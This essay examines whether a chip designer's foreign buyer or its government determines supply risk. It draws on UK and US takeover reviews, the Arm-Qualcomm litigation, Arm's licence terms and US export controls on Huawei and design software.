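The 2017 sale of Imagination is the best evidence for judging a buyer by the state behind it. At the time, the buyer could plausibly present itself as a financial investor that would leave the managers alone. A reviewer would have found little proof of harmful intent, but could have seen from the source of the money that a government had the means to take control later. That government's investment company tried to use its position three years later, when Britain had no easy way to undo the sale.

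However, the dispute was mainly about technology transfer. Nobody showed that China Reform intended to stop licensing graphics designs to British customers. Imagination also had rivals, and Apple, once its largest customer, had already announced that it would design its own graphics processors.

### FTDI and the risk to infrastructure

Future Technology Devices International (FTDI) is a more promising place to look for dependence in a British order. The company is registered in Glasgow, but its management and research are in Singapore. It designs chips, made by other companies, that let equipment communicate with a computer through a USB port. In December 2021 a holding company owned by five Chinese funds bought 80.2% of its shares. Caixin's *Chinese Consortium Forced to Sell U.K. Chipmaker FTDI in National Security Crackdown* (2026) put the price at $414 million. JAC Capital, a private equity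 company backed by the Chinese state, manages the funds.

In November 2024, the minister ordered the holding company to sell its entire stake. The UK government's *Acquisition of 80.2% of shares in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2024) gives his two grounds: that others might use British semiconductor technology against Britain's security, and that FTDI's ownership might endanger critical national infrastructure that uses its products.

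A reader of that notice would naturally treat FTDI as another technology transfer case with an extra worry attached. The owners' legal challenge revealed that officials had seen it the other way round. The High Court's *FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025) sets out the sequence:

- In May 2024 officials told the companies of only one risk, the transfer of technology to China.
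- After a meeting between departments on 30 July, they became concerned about infrastructure, and a month later they added that risk in a second letter.
- In October they advised the minister that an order based on technology transfer would be "neither necessary nor proportionate". They recommended a forced sale solely because JAC Capital's control could be used to disrupt infrastructure.

The judgment does not explain why technology transfer was dropped as a ground, possibly because Chinese investors had already controlled the company for nearly three years and a sale could not take back what they had learned. The published grounds of a security order are an unreliable guide to which ground mattered most. The same caution applies to the table's other entries.

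On the public evidence, FTDI would fail Moran's test, although the infrastructure ground at first resembles supply dependence. Li, in *UK Deadline Triggers Forced Sale of Chinese Stake in Chipmaker FTDI*, put FTDI's share of the world market for this type of chip at close to 20%. The company told officials that several suppliers sold similar products at similar prices, that it had very few British customers and that it could find no British infrastructure that relied on it. In 2022, while looking into a different Chinese investor, officials had asked how easily customers could switch to competitors' products. They evidently thought the question relevant, but their answer is not public.

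They had also asked whether customers could stop depending on FTDI's software. A computer communicates with these chips through a driver, a small program that the supplier can update. FTDI said it could not manipulate its products after selling them. But in 2014 the company had released a Windows driver that stopped counterfeit copies of its chips from working. An owner that wanted to disrupt a factory or a power network might therefore do more damage by releasing a bad update than by refusing to sell new chips.

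The later sale of FTDI makes sabotage or infiltration a more likely explanation than denial of supply. On 1 July 2026 the government allowed Willow Vision to buy the 80.2% stake, subject to conditions on payments, communications between the parties and FTDI's later activities. The UK government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026) gives only one risk, that someone might use FTDI's "past ownership" to endanger infrastructure. A former owner cannot withhold future chips, but it might know the weak points in existing ones, keep contacts among the staff, or have left something behind.

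If that reading is right, FTDI fits the view that the risk depends on the buyer's government. A hostile state could exploit access to widely used chips even if customers could easily buy other brands, because the chips already in their equipment would remain. But the case would then not be a precedent for blocking a friendly buyer on dependence alone. However, some of the evidence is secret, and the government may know of a particular system that could not work without FTDI.

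The courts left the decision in place. In January 2025 judges refused to suspend the order while the owners challenged it, and on 25 July the High Court dismissed the main claim, as the law firm Ashurst recorded in *High Court rejects second judicial review challenge of NSIA final order*. The court decided that a six-month time limit had not started in 2022, when officials saw signs of the 2021 purchase but did not recognise its importance. *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime*, a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, adds that the judges accepted there had been a procedural flaw but did not think it serious enough to invalidate the order.

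### More recent decisions

The HieFo order is the clearest recent example of a government citing supply concerns against a Chinese-linked buyer. Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) explains that HieFo is a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen. HieFo bought part of the American company EMCORE, including a factory that makes chips from indium phosphide, a material useful in fibre-optic equipment. It notified CFIUS only after the committee's staff had started asking questions. The Treasury identified risks that HieFo would gain access to EMCORE's know-how and that it might divert the supply of chips away from the United States.

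A buyer's nationality helps make the fear of diversion credible, since an owner with ties to China might prefer Chinese customers in a shortage. The fear applies less directly to a licensor such as Arm, which can send the same core design to both Shanghai and Texas, while a factory can send each chip to only one of them. A licensor's scarce resource is its engineers' time, which an owner would divert by having them work first on what its own country wanted.

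The British decision closest in subject to the Arm case is a small one involving Agile Analog, which licenses designs for analogue circuits, the parts of a chip that handle continuously varying signals such as voltage or temperature. In 2025 the investment company Delin Ventures raised its holding in Agile Analog to more than 75%. Menon (2025), in *Delin's control of UK's Agile cleared with security conditions*, reported that Delin's founder, the Georgian-born entrepreneur Igor Linshits, had been a developer of the Russian internet company mail.ru. The government's published reasons do not mention him or any foreign state.

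The UK government's *Acquisition of an additional 48.9% shareholding in Agile Analog Limited* (2025) refers to Agile Analog's "role as a supplier to the microelectronics industry". That phrase would cover both a loss of supply and a supplier that passed compromised designs to its customers. The conditions do not settle which risk the government meant. It required security vetting for some directors, set rules for how the board makes decisions, and demanded advance notice before any intellectual property moved to Delin. The published summary includes no requirement that Agile Analog keep supplying anyone.

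Allied buyers receive orders too. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), a running list, includes one for the American company IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics, a British quantum computing company. The purchase went ahead. British practice therefore fits a weaker form of the nationality view better than the strict form, in which an ally's ownership is tolerable whatever the dependence. Ministers see risks in purchases by allied companies but usually think conditions can control them, and they are readier to force a sale when the owner answers to China.

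That difference is sensible because conditions work only if the owner obeys them or the government can punish it for disobeying. An American company with large interests in Britain has a lot to lose, and its home government is unlikely to tell it to break the conditions. A reviewer may doubt that a Chinese state-backed fund could keep to them if Beijing ordered otherwise. Nationality is therefore relevant to supply as well as to espionage, because it affects how far a reviewer can rely on conditions to protect supply.

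### SoftBank and Nvidia

If the buyer's government decided the risk, Britain should have treated Japan's SoftBank and America's Nvidia alike. Both countries are allies, and Britain's intelligence ties with the United States are closer. Ministers let SoftBank buy Arm in 2016 without a security review, but intervened against Nvidia's bid five years later.

SoftBank announced its £24.3 billion offer for Arm in July 2016, less than a month after Britain voted to leave the European Union. Ministers already had the power to intervene in mergers on national security grounds if a deal met the size or market share thresholds of the Enterprise Act. They instead welcomed this one as proof that foreigners still wanted to invest in Britain. SoftBank promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and hire more staff, and the sale closed in September. The government published no security assessment, so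 it is impossible to know whether officials dismissed dependence as a risk or never considered it.

Nvidia competed with Arm's customers and SoftBank did not, which explains the UK's different treatment of their bids for Arm better than nationality does. The CMA's competition findings and three of the five security risks DCMS identified stemmed from that rivalry.

Rivalry does not explain every objection. The worry about Britain's autonomy in defence could have applied to SoftBank too, and the outsiders' objection to American export rules had nothing to do with rivalry. That objection concerns the powers of the buyer's government rather than its friendliness. An ally that has wide powers over technology and habitually uses them could be a riskier home for Arm than an ally without them.

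The rules and the political mood had also changed. In 2018 Britain cut the turnover threshold for reviewing sales of processor designers from £70 million to £1 million. The dispute at Imagination followed in April 2020, five months before Nvidia announced its bid, and new investment screening legislation was in Parliament by the end of that year. A minister in 2021 might well have looked harder at SoftBank too. The friendliness of the buyer's government explains none of the difference between the two cases, but with only two purchases to compare, nobody can say how much of it came from the buyer and how much from the date.

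### Broadcom and Qualcomm

The American order against Broadcom is even harder to reconcile with the nationality view. Broadcom had its legal home in Singapore, a friendly country, and most of its staff and facilities in the United States. On 2 November 2017 its chief executive, Hock Tan, announced beside President Trump in the Oval Office that the company would move its legal home to America. Within days it launched a hostile bid for Qualcomm, eventually worth $117 billion, and nominated its own candidates for a majority of Qualcomm's board.

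Qualcomm asked CFIUS to intervene in January 2018. On 4 March, two days before shareholders were due to vote, the committee ordered Qualcomm to postpone the meeting. In a letter the next day, the Treasury explained the unclassified part of the committee's reasoning in unusual detail.

The Treasury worried mainly about what Broadcom would do to Qualcomm's research. Broadcom had arranged $106 billion of loans and seemed to want a "private equity"-style business, with less long-term investment and more short-term profit. The Treasury cited press reports that Broadcom had spent six times as much on acquisitions as on research over the previous dozen years. Like Arm, Qualcomm earned much of its income from licensing, and it used the income from its patents to pay for research. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, had called Qualcomm's licensing model "broken" without explaining how he would replace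 it.

The next step in the argument concerned 5G, the mobile network technology then in development. Companies that do the most research tend to have the most influence over the technical standards that everyone must follow. The Treasury feared that if Qualcomm weakened, Chinese companies, especially Huawei, would take over its influence on those standards. It reported that Huawei already owned about 10% of the patents essential to 5G.

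As a separate ground, the Treasury wrote that "limitation or cessation of supply" could harm national security. Qualcomm was the only supplier under some classified Defense Department contracts, and defence programmes relied on continued access to its products. The Treasury did not claim that Broadcom intended to stop supplying the Pentagon. This resembles the imaginary sale of Calder to Brandt.

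Broadcom (2018) tried to answer these fears in an open letter to Congress on 9 March. It pledged to make the United States the leader in 5G, to create a $1.5 billion fund, and not to sell critical national security assets to foreign buyers. It also pointed out that about 90% of its shareholders were in the United States. President Trump prohibited the takeover three days later. The White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* gives no detailed reasons but includes the required finding that other laws were inadequate.

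Defenders of the nationality view can reply that the case was about China. In its letter, the Treasury mentioned Broadcom's "relationships with third party foreign entities", which observers took as a reference to Huawei, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Broadcom-Qualcomm Blocked Deal Shows Expanding CFIUS Reach in High-Tech Sector*. The Treasury also wrote that a significant part of the concerns was classified. If the classified material included evidence of Chinese influence over Broadcom, the case would fit the nationality view.

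According to the public reasoning, though, China would have gained from the deal without owning anything. Under a rule based only on the buyer's government, Broadcom's bid would have been approved, because Singapore had no quarrel with the United States. To reach the President's decision, a reviewer had to study the buyer's debts and business plan and ask who would benefit if Qualcomm declined. All four earlier presidential blocks had involved Chinese buyers, so this one departed from the pattern.

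Leiter, Schlager and colleagues (2018), in *Broadcom's Blocked Acquisition of Qualcomm*, pointed out that much of the government's reasoning would apply equally to an American buyer that planned to cut Qualcomm's research, but CFIUS would have no power over that buyer. Broadcom expected to complete its move to the United States by 6 May. After that, the same managers could have made the same bid with the same debt, and CFIUS would have struggled to treat them as foreign. Leiter and colleagues suspected that this date explained why CFIUS acted before the companies had signed an agreement.

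Broadcom's nationality decided whether the government had jurisdiction but contributed little to the danger the government described. Governments may therefore need another way to protect research they depend on, whoever owns it, since an allied owner won't necessarily protect it.

### Arm's Chinese joint venture

A correct judgement about a buyer's government can go out of date, because the buyer may later share control with someone else. In 2018, under SoftBank, Arm sold 51% of its Chinese subsidiary for $775 million to investors led by a Chinese private equity firm. The new joint venture, usually called Arm China, had the exclusive right to license Arm's designs to customers in China.

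Two years later the venture's board voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Wu disputed the decision and refused to leave. He held the company's official seal, which Chinese businesses use to authorise contracts, and was still its registered legal representative, so Arm could not direct the company that sold its designs in one of its largest markets. Arm and the largest Chinese investor both wanted him out, but they could not install new leaders until the authorities in Shenzhen registered a replacement in April 2022.

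A review of SoftBank's nationality in 2016 would have missed this risk. Japan's government was friendly throughout, and SoftBank did not want to lose control of anything. The risk came from a commercial decision two years after the purchase and from Chinese company law. Someone focused on rival states could fairly answer that the trouble still arose in China, and that Britain should have watched for any transfer of control there. But that would require monitoring the company for as long as the country depends on it, and a single decision about the buyer cannot provide that.

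The dispute did limited damage to supply outside China. Arm's engineers in Cambridge and elsewhere kept designing cores, and customers in Britain did not need Wu's seal to license them. The harm would have been greater if the venture had been the only team maintaining a core used in British equipment. To judge that danger, a reviewer would need to know where the engineers worked and who could give them orders, as well as the owner's home country.

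## Whether an owner can withhold designs from existing customers

Arm still wanted to supply its customers in Britain throughout the dispute over Arm China. A government that fears dependence has to consider a different case, in which the owner fully controls the engineers and wants to withhold designs. The harm such an owner could do depends on what its customers already have and what their contracts entitle them to receive later. If existing licences protected everything a country needs, dependence alone would be a poor reason to block a sale.

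### What a customer keeps

Licence contracts are confidential, but Arm outlined their general form in a July 2026 filing. Customers generally get the right to use a design "for specific applications for a finite or perpetual term". Arm separately promises technical support, patches and bug fixes, but only for a set support term.

Suppose a hostile owner buys a licensor and decides to do as little for an existing customer as it can get away with:

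| What the customer wants | What it needs from the licensor | What the owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| To keep using chips it has already made | Nothing | Very little |
| To make more chips of an existing design | Continuing permission, which may be permanent | Accuse the customer of breaking the contract and try to end the licence |
| To design a new chip around an old core | Permission that still covers new designs and the intended use | Let the permission expire, or refuse the new use |
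| To use a new core | A new licence, or a subscription that includes the core | Refuse, delay or charge more |
| To repair a security flaw | Information about the flaw, and usually a fix | Stop helping when the support term ends |
| To get technical help | Engineers' time | Answer slowly, then stop when the support term ends |

Chips already made are the safest, because they keep working without the licensor's help or approval.

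Chips already designed are nearly as safe if the customer has a perpetual right to manufacture them. NVIDIA and Arm made this argument to the CMA in 2021, saying that customers had long contracts and perpetual manufacturing rights. A licence can set one time limit for starting new designs and another for making chips. A customer with five years to design and a permanent right to manufacture can keep ordering the same chip from TSMC for decades, as long as it pays the royalties. If the right to manufacture also ends after five years, the customer would have to renegotiate or stop. Arm's filing mentions both finite and perpetual terms but doesn't give the share of customers with each.

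Even a permanent right may not cover everything a customer needs. Foundries eventually close old production lines, and moving a chip to a newer line means laying out its circuits again, which a contract might treat as a new design. Because the right is limited to "specific applications", a company with permission to use a core in car dashboards may also need new permission to put it in a missile.

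Repairs are harder to secure. Nobody can remove a flaw from a finished chip, so the usual fix is to change the software so that it avoids the faulty circuit, and to correct the core for later batches. A customer that holds the readable design code (RTL) could try to correct the core itself, but it would need a licence to change the code and engineers who understand somebody else's design.

New cores are the hardest designs for customers to secure in advance. Some of Arm's customers pay for access to a library of its current and future designs. Other subscriptions include unspecified future designs only on a "when-and-if-available" basis. Under that wording, an owner that stops developing cores for a customer's market has no new designs to deliver to that customer.

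### Refusal, delay and favouritism

Competition lawyers distinguish total foreclosure, refusing to supply rivals, from partial foreclosure, supplying them on worse terms. The CMA found that Nvidia could have done either with Arm's designs, by restricting or downgrading rivals' future access or by developing and releasing designs in a way that favoured its own products.

Delay is the easiest method to picture. Suppose Arm finishes a new server core in January 2028 and Nvidia's engineers start using it immediately, while a rival receives it a year later. Each company needs two years to turn the core into a chip, and chips of that generation sell well until the end of 2032. Nvidia therefore gets three years of good sales, while the rival gets two. Arm would not have breached the rival's contract if it promised the core only on general release.

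An owner could also lower quality without shipping anything obviously defective. It might put its best engineers on the cores that Nvidia planned to use and give the others less testing and slower support. Or it might tailor new cores to Nvidia's graphics processors. Every customer could license those cores on the same terms, but they would be worth less to a company that made its own graphics processors. Tailoring would be the hardest of these methods to prove, because the engineers could give a credible technical reason for each choice.

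Contracts do little about any of this, and Nvidia and Arm came close to conceding the point. They argued that an independent Arm would be worse for customers because licensees would have "no binding and enforceable assurance" that Arm would invest in any market or product. They complained that Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell, as "mere licensees", had been unable to direct Arm to make the investments that data centres needed. Nvidia was offering binding commitments to fill that gap, since without them the owner decides what to develop.

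An owner would also lose less money through slow neglect than through a sudden refusal. In the quarter to June 2026, royalties made up $715 million of Arm's $1,289 million in revenue, and most of those royalties came from designs delivered in earlier periods. An owner that stopped licensing new cores would lose licence fees immediately but would keep collecting royalties on old cores for years.

British customers have little bargaining power of their own. Companies based outside the United States, China, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea provided only $132 million of that quarter's revenue, about a tenth. Britain's share must be smaller, so an owner could lose every British licensee without losing much income.

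Nvidia and Arm therefore had the better argument about designs customers already held, assuming the owner kept to its contracts, but the CMA had the better one about future designs.

### A fifteen-year product on a five-year licence

Merrow is an imaginary British company that makes navigation units for armoured vehicles. In January 2027 it signs a five-year licence for a small core. The licence provides technical support and lets Merrow start new designs until the end of 2031. Merrow may go on manufacturing any chip it has finished by then. The units enter service in January 2030, and the army expects to use them until the end of 2044.

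A hostile owner buys the licensor in the month the units enter service, and does everything the contract requires but nothing more.

| Date | What the owner withholds | Effect on Merrow |
|---|---|---|
| 2030–2031 | Nothing that the contract covers | Production continues, with support and fixes |
| From 2032 | Support, fixes and permission for new designs | Production continues, with no immediate harm |
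| 2034 | Help with a newly discovered flaw in the core | Merrow must find its own workaround or leave the units insecure |
| 2036 | Permission to adapt the chip when its foundry closes the production line | Merrow must buy a stockpile or change processors |
| 2038 | A faster core for a planned upgrade | Merrow must change processors or abandon the upgrade |

Losing access first harms the customer in 2034, four years after the takeover, and doesn't threaten production until 2036. The dates of the flaw and the foundry's closure are invented, and real ones would depend partly on luck. But the order is realistic, because losing fixes usually matters before losing the ability to make chips.

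A stockpile would solve the production problem cheaply. If Merrow needs 1,500 chips a year for new units and repairs, a final order of 12,000 would last from 2037 to the end of 2044. The stockpile would not fix the flaw, since all 12,000 chips would have it.

The result is much worse if the owner takes over in January 2028, when Merrow is halfway through its design and its engineers have questions for the licensor every week. An owner that took six weeks instead of two days to answer each question might delay the units by a year without clearly breaking a promise to provide support. A reviewer should therefore ask which military products are still in design at the time of a sale, as well as which are in service.

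The wording of the licence matters just as much. If Merrow's right to manufacture ended with its right to design, the owner could stop production in January 2032, two years after the purchase. A reviewer who knew that Merrow depended on the core but had not read its contract could not tell whether the army had two years to prepare or more than six.

### Arm and Qualcomm in court

Merrow's owner obeys the contract, but a real owner might break it or accuse the customer of breaking it first. The long dispute between Arm and Qualcomm is the best available evidence of what happens in such cases, although both are commercial companies and neither was trying to harm anyone's security.

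The dispute between Arm and Qualcomm began with Nuvia, a start-up that employed engineers from Arm and Apple and held its own Arm architecture licence. Qualcomm bought Nuvia in 2021 for $1.4 billion to design its own processors instead of using Arm's cores. In a 2022 statement, Arm said that Qualcomm had tried to transfer Nuvia's licences without Arm's consent, which Arm's agreements normally require, and that the licences had therefore ended in March 2022.

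Arm sued Qualcomm in federal court in Delaware on 31 August 2022. According to Qualcomm's quarterly report to investors (Qualcomm, 2026), Arm asked the court to order Qualcomm to stop using and destroy all technology developed under Nuvia's licence. Arm said this included Oryon, Qualcomm's new family of cores. Qualcomm answered that its own architecture licence covered them.

The consent rule could give a hostile owner influence over companies like Merrow. If Merrow wanted to merge with another British defence company, it might need the owner's approval to keep its licence. The owner could refuse or ask for a high price, without having to cancel anything.

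On 22 October 2024, while its suit against Qualcomm was awaiting trial, Arm gave Qualcomm notice of alleged breaches. It claimed the right to end Qualcomm's architecture licence, on which Qualcomm's defence rested, if Qualcomm did not cure them within 60 days. One of the alleged breaches was that Qualcomm had sued Arm. A customer that sues to enforce its contract may therefore give a determined licensor another excuse to end it.

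The jury returned its verdict in Arm's suit on 20 December 2024, one day before the 60 days ran out. It found that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's licence and that Qualcomm's own licence covered the processors containing Nuvia's designs. It could not agree whether Nuvia had breached its licence. On 8 January 2025 Arm withdrew the notice and said it had no current plan to end Qualcomm's licence, though it reserved its rights while the litigation continued.

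Judge Maryellen Noreika refused Arm's requests to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, according to Reuters' *Arm plans to appeal final ruling in Qualcomm dispute* (2025). Her final judgment of 30 September 2025 also decided the remaining claim in Nuvia's favour. Arm appealed the next day, and the appeal was still pending when Qualcomm filed its quarterly report in the summer of 2026.

### Qualcomm's own suit

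Qualcomm's separate suit against Arm, filed in April 2024, bears more directly on withholding. Qualcomm alleged that Arm had failed to provide materials it was entitled to under its architecture licence. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2* identified these as software patches and verification tools, including the Arm Compliance Kit. Qualcomm wanted them to test its custom processors.

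NVIDIA and Arm mentioned in passing in 2021 that the fees architecture licensees pay Arm also cover "verification collateral", which is material for checking that a processor follows the instruction set correctly. A processor that handles one rare command wrongly may run a phone for months and then corrupt its data. So a company with an architecture licence may still need regular help from Arm, even when its own engineers designed every circuit in the core.

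Qualcomm later added complaints that Arm had improperly tried to end the licence and had publicised the attempt. It also claimed that Arm had failed to offer other technology at commercially reasonable prices and to negotiate certain terms in good faith.

On 13 October 2026, after a five-day trial, a Delaware jury found that Arm had breached the licence agreement and interfered in Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta, and awarded Qualcomm $2 (Law360, *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial*). The award was $1 for each of the two claims, and the jury rejected Qualcomm's other four (EconoTimes, *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2*, 2026). Both companies declared victory.

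Qualcomm had accused Arm of breaching the architecture licence both by withholding materials and by failing to negotiate in good faith. The finding of a breach does not by itself show which of these promises Arm broke. A breach by withholding materials would be much stronger evidence that a licensor can damage a customer's products while a contract is in force.

The case is not over. Qualcomm had asked for damages and an order making Arm comply with its obligations, and Tom's Hardware reported that the judge could still suspend royalty fees for five years. In *Qualcomm awarded $2 in battle against Arm*, Diaz (2026) also expected the companies to return to court.

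### What the dispute means for a defence supplier

Qualcomm kept its licence after the dispute and went on selling its processors. In the nine months to June 2026, its chip business took in $28.2 billion, only about 1% less than a year earlier. Many things affect that figure, but Qualcomm would probably have lost more if its main supplier had severely damaged its business. This is evidence for Nvidia and Arm's view that contracts protect existing customers.

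Merrow could not count on the same result. Qualcomm can pay lawyers for years and has thousands of engineers to work around a missing tool, yet it still waited two and a half years from filing suit to the verdict. A wait that long in the middle of Merrow's design would delay the army's navigation units even if Merrow won every claim.

The jury may have awarded only $2 because it thought Arm's conduct did Qualcomm little harm, which would be reassuring. Or Qualcomm may have suffered harm that it could not prove in dollars, which is consistent with Arm's argument that there was no significant financial damage. The second possibility should worry a defence ministry more. An army with an insecure radio has lost no sales, so damages would be a poor remedy even if a court awarded them. The army needs a security patch, which it would get only if a court ordered the supplier to deliver it and the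 supplier complied promptly.

The dispute is also a poor guide for the customers with the most to lose, such as MediaTek, which relies on Arm for new cores, whereas Qualcomm designs its own. The case did not involve an owner that was willing to defy a court, or one whose government had ordered it to stop supplying. Qualcomm also knew what it wanted from Arm and could complain when it did not arrive, but a small customer might never learn that the owner had moved its best engineers to another product.

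The lawsuits matter to the debate over foreign takeovers mainly as evidence about motive. Arm claimed the right to end a major customer's licence in a dispute about contracts and money, with no hostile state behind it. This is a reason not to judge supply risk by the buyer's government alone.

### Arm as a rival to its customers

Arm now has a stronger reason to treat some customers badly, because the Arm AGI CPU, a data-centre processor it introduced in March 2026, competes with chips those customers design.

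The invented figures used earlier for Nvidia show how this changes Arm's incentives. Arm earns a $20 royalty when a customer sells a $1,000 server processor. If the buyer chooses Arm's own processor instead, and Arm makes $500 profit on it, Arm is $480 better off. Arm could win more of those sales by giving its own chip designers each new core six months early, or by sending them the best engineers, which is the kind of favouritism the CMA feared from Nvidia.

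Arm also has reasons not to withhold designs. Its customers still provide nearly all its income, and some of them could design their own cores or buy other companies' chips if they stopped trusting it. Arm may depend less on these customers as its own chip sales grow. Wang reported that Arm expects to list chip sales as a separate category of revenue, alongside licences and royalties, in its 2028 financial year.

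The jury's finding that Arm interfered with Qualcomm's relationship with Meta does not establish that Arm was trying to win Meta's business for its own chip, though Meta's help in developing Arm's new processor may suggest that motive.

In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Arm was trying to monopolise parts of the chip market illegally. Its sources, who were unnamed because the inquiry was confidential, said the FTC was examining whether Arm would refuse to license processor designs (total foreclosure) or lower their quality (partial foreclosure). Free Malaysia Today's *Arm Holdings to face US antitrust probe over chip tech* (2026) added that this question concerned a period when Arm was "ramping up efforts to develop its own chips", and that the FTC had told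 Arm earlier in the year to preserve documents.

Tom's Hardware's *US FTC reportedly launches antitrust probe into Arm* linked the inquiry to Arm's own processor, but the FTC could have contacted Arm before the processor's launch in March. Other regulators were looking at Arm's licensing before then. South Korean officials reportedly inspected its Seoul offices in 2025, and European regulators have received complaints, according to Techstrong.it. Arm has dismissed Qualcomm's allegations as an attempt to gain leverage in a business dispute. In its July 2026 filing, Arm told investors it did not expect any pending legal matter to seriously affect its finances.

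The FTC's inquiry tests the argument for competition law better than Nvidia's abandoned bid does, because it concerns how a licensor treats its existing customers. But even a successful case might do little for a customer like Merrow, whose small core is unrelated to the data-centre chips that Arm now sells.

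## Whether the owner's government can stop the supply

Contracts and antitrust law can restrain a licensor that wants to favour its own chips, but they do little for a customer if a government forbids the licensor to supply it. Arm has promised some key customers that they can license its latest products as soon as any other customer can, according to its annual report for the year to March 2025. If a government banned exports to one of those customers, Arm could not legally keep that promise.

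Arm already had American offices, engineers and customers when SoftBank owned it, which gave Washington some power over the company. Opponents of Nvidia's bid feared that an American owner would bring Arm under American export rules, but the takeover could only have added to the power Washington had.

### How American rules apply to a British design

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which products need a licence before anyone may send them to particular countries or customers. Its rules depend mainly on where a product's technology comes from and much less on who owns the seller. They cover an Arm design in any of these situations:

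- Arm's engineers developed it in the United States, or Arm sends it from there.
- It contains controlled American technology worth more than a set share of its value. The usual threshold is 25%. For embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea it is 10%, and for a few products, including some high-performance computers, any amount is enough.
- It is the direct product of certain American technology or software, and BIS has extended its rules to that kind of product, destination or customer. This is the foreign direct product rule, which has no percentage threshold.

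Suppose Arm charges $10 million for a core, of which $2 million is for controlled technology from its engineers in Texas. The American share is 20%, so the core stays below the usual threshold. Nvidia then adds Californian graphics technology worth $3 million and raises the price to $13 million. The American share rises to $5 million out of $13 million, or 38%, and the core falls under American rules. This is roughly what Hauser meant when he said Nvidia would "contaminate" Arm's designs.

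However, American technology counts towards the threshold only if it would need a licence for the country it is going to. Ordinary processor technology rarely needs one for Britain, so the counted American share of a core for a British customer could be close to zero even if much of the core was designed in California. To cut that customer off, BIS would first have to impose a new licence requirement. It can do so quickly, by letter, and the requirement can cover a transfer between two companies in the same foreign country.

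The US government can also stop the customer's chips at the factory without restricting Arm. TSMC uses American equipment, and most chip companies use American design software, so the foreign direct product rule can cover a finished chip even if its processor design is entirely British.

### Arm stops work with Huawei

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American products. On 16 May Arm told its staff to halt "all active contracts, support entitlements, and any pending engagements" with Huawei, according to the BBC's *Huawei*. Staff could not deliver code or updates to Huawei or its chip design company, HiSilicon. If they met Huawei's engineers at an industry event, they had to politely decline to discuss work, and Arm warned them that they could be personally liable for breaking the rules.

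Arm explained the halt in its memo by saying that its designs contained "US origin technology". But there is no public evidence that an American official ordered it. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the ban applied to American companies and so did not cover Arm, which was Japanese-owned and based in Britain. The BBC could not establish whether Arm had taken advice from the Commerce Department or was relying on its own reading of the rules. When the US government relaxed some of the restrictions for 90 days, Arm decided that the reprieve did not apply to it.

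The halt lasted about five months. In late October, Reuters' *ARM to continue supplying chip technology to Huawei* (2019) reported that Arm's lawyers had concluded its technology was of British origin. RCR Wireless News (2019) quoted an Arm spokeswoman who described v8 and v9, two generations of the instruction set, as British in origin and said Arm could support HiSilicon on v8 and its successor. She did not mention particular cores. A core from Arm's Texas office might have been harder to describe as British, so the resumption may have been partial.

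Huawei coped with the halt better than observers expected. One analyst told the BBC that losing Arm was an "insurmountable obstacle". A source at Arm did not expect the ban to affect Huawei's upcoming phone processor, the Kirin 985, but thought Huawei would probably have to rebuild the next one from scratch. Huawei could still make its existing chips. Counterpoint Research's *ARM Officially Announces It Will Continue to Supply Huawei and HiSilicon* (2019) noted that Huawei held a perpetual licence for the v8 instruction set. Huawei launched a new phone processor, the Kirin 990, that September, while the halt was still in force.

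Huawei suffered much more in 2020, when BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for it. TSMC stopped supplying it that September. Huawei sold phones containing processors it had in stock, and did not release a new advanced processor until 2023, when a Chinese factory made one that still used Arm's instruction set.

The episode weakens the case against Nvidia, because Arm obeyed Washington within days under a Japanese owner. But Nvidia's opponents can point out that Arm's British origins eventually let it resume work without an American licence, and argue that an American parent might have been much less willing to look for a way to do so.

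### The fastest server designs

The next restriction applied to a product rather than a customer. In December 2022, Reuters' *U.S., UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs* (2022) relayed a Financial Times report that the Chinese company Alibaba could not buy Arm's latest Neoverse V cores, its fastest server designs. Arm had concluded that neither the United States nor Britain would approve the sale. According to The Wire China, Arm made this decision after the United States tightened its controls in October 2022.

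This restriction has lasted far longer than the Huawei halt. In its 2023 filing for the share listing, Arm still thought it "unlikely" that either government would grant a licence for some of its high-performance cores (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). In its annual report for the year to March 2025, Arm again listed Neoverse V as needing permission from both governments.

Chinese customers adapted by licensing slower Arm cores below the limits, and some put more work into RISC-V. Arm told investors that the lost sales had not materially affected its business. China's share of Arm's revenue fell from 25% to 19% in two years, but revenue from China grew by 7% in the second year, so the restriction explains at most part of the fall.

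American ownership of Arm would have made no difference to Alibaba, because Britain's own controls covered the same cores. The Alibaba case is therefore weak evidence of what Nvidia's purchase would have changed, even though it is the example that looks most like American control of Arm.

Washington may find it harder to restrict processors in general than the top server cores. In June 2026, Cherney's *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip* reported that Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, thought AI processors would be difficult to keep out of China because the same products have many other uses. Haas has a commercial interest in selling processors, but his point is reasonable. That difficulty would not protect a single company that Washington named, because BIS would not need to work out how that company used its processors.

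### Five weeks without design software

In late May 2025 BIS restricted sales to China of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out and check chips. It wrote to the three main suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and the German company Siemens. Cadence now needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a country if one of the parties was in China (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). BIS cited the risk of military use.

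The letters had immediate effects in a market where the three companies together held a share of more than 70%, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS rescinds is-informed letter restrictions for chip design, energy companies* (2025) reported that Cadence's letter was dated 23 May and that Synopsys received its own on 29 May. BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July. Synopsys (2025) said that day that it was working to restore access to the products in China, so some customers had lost the use of software as well as the chance to buy it.

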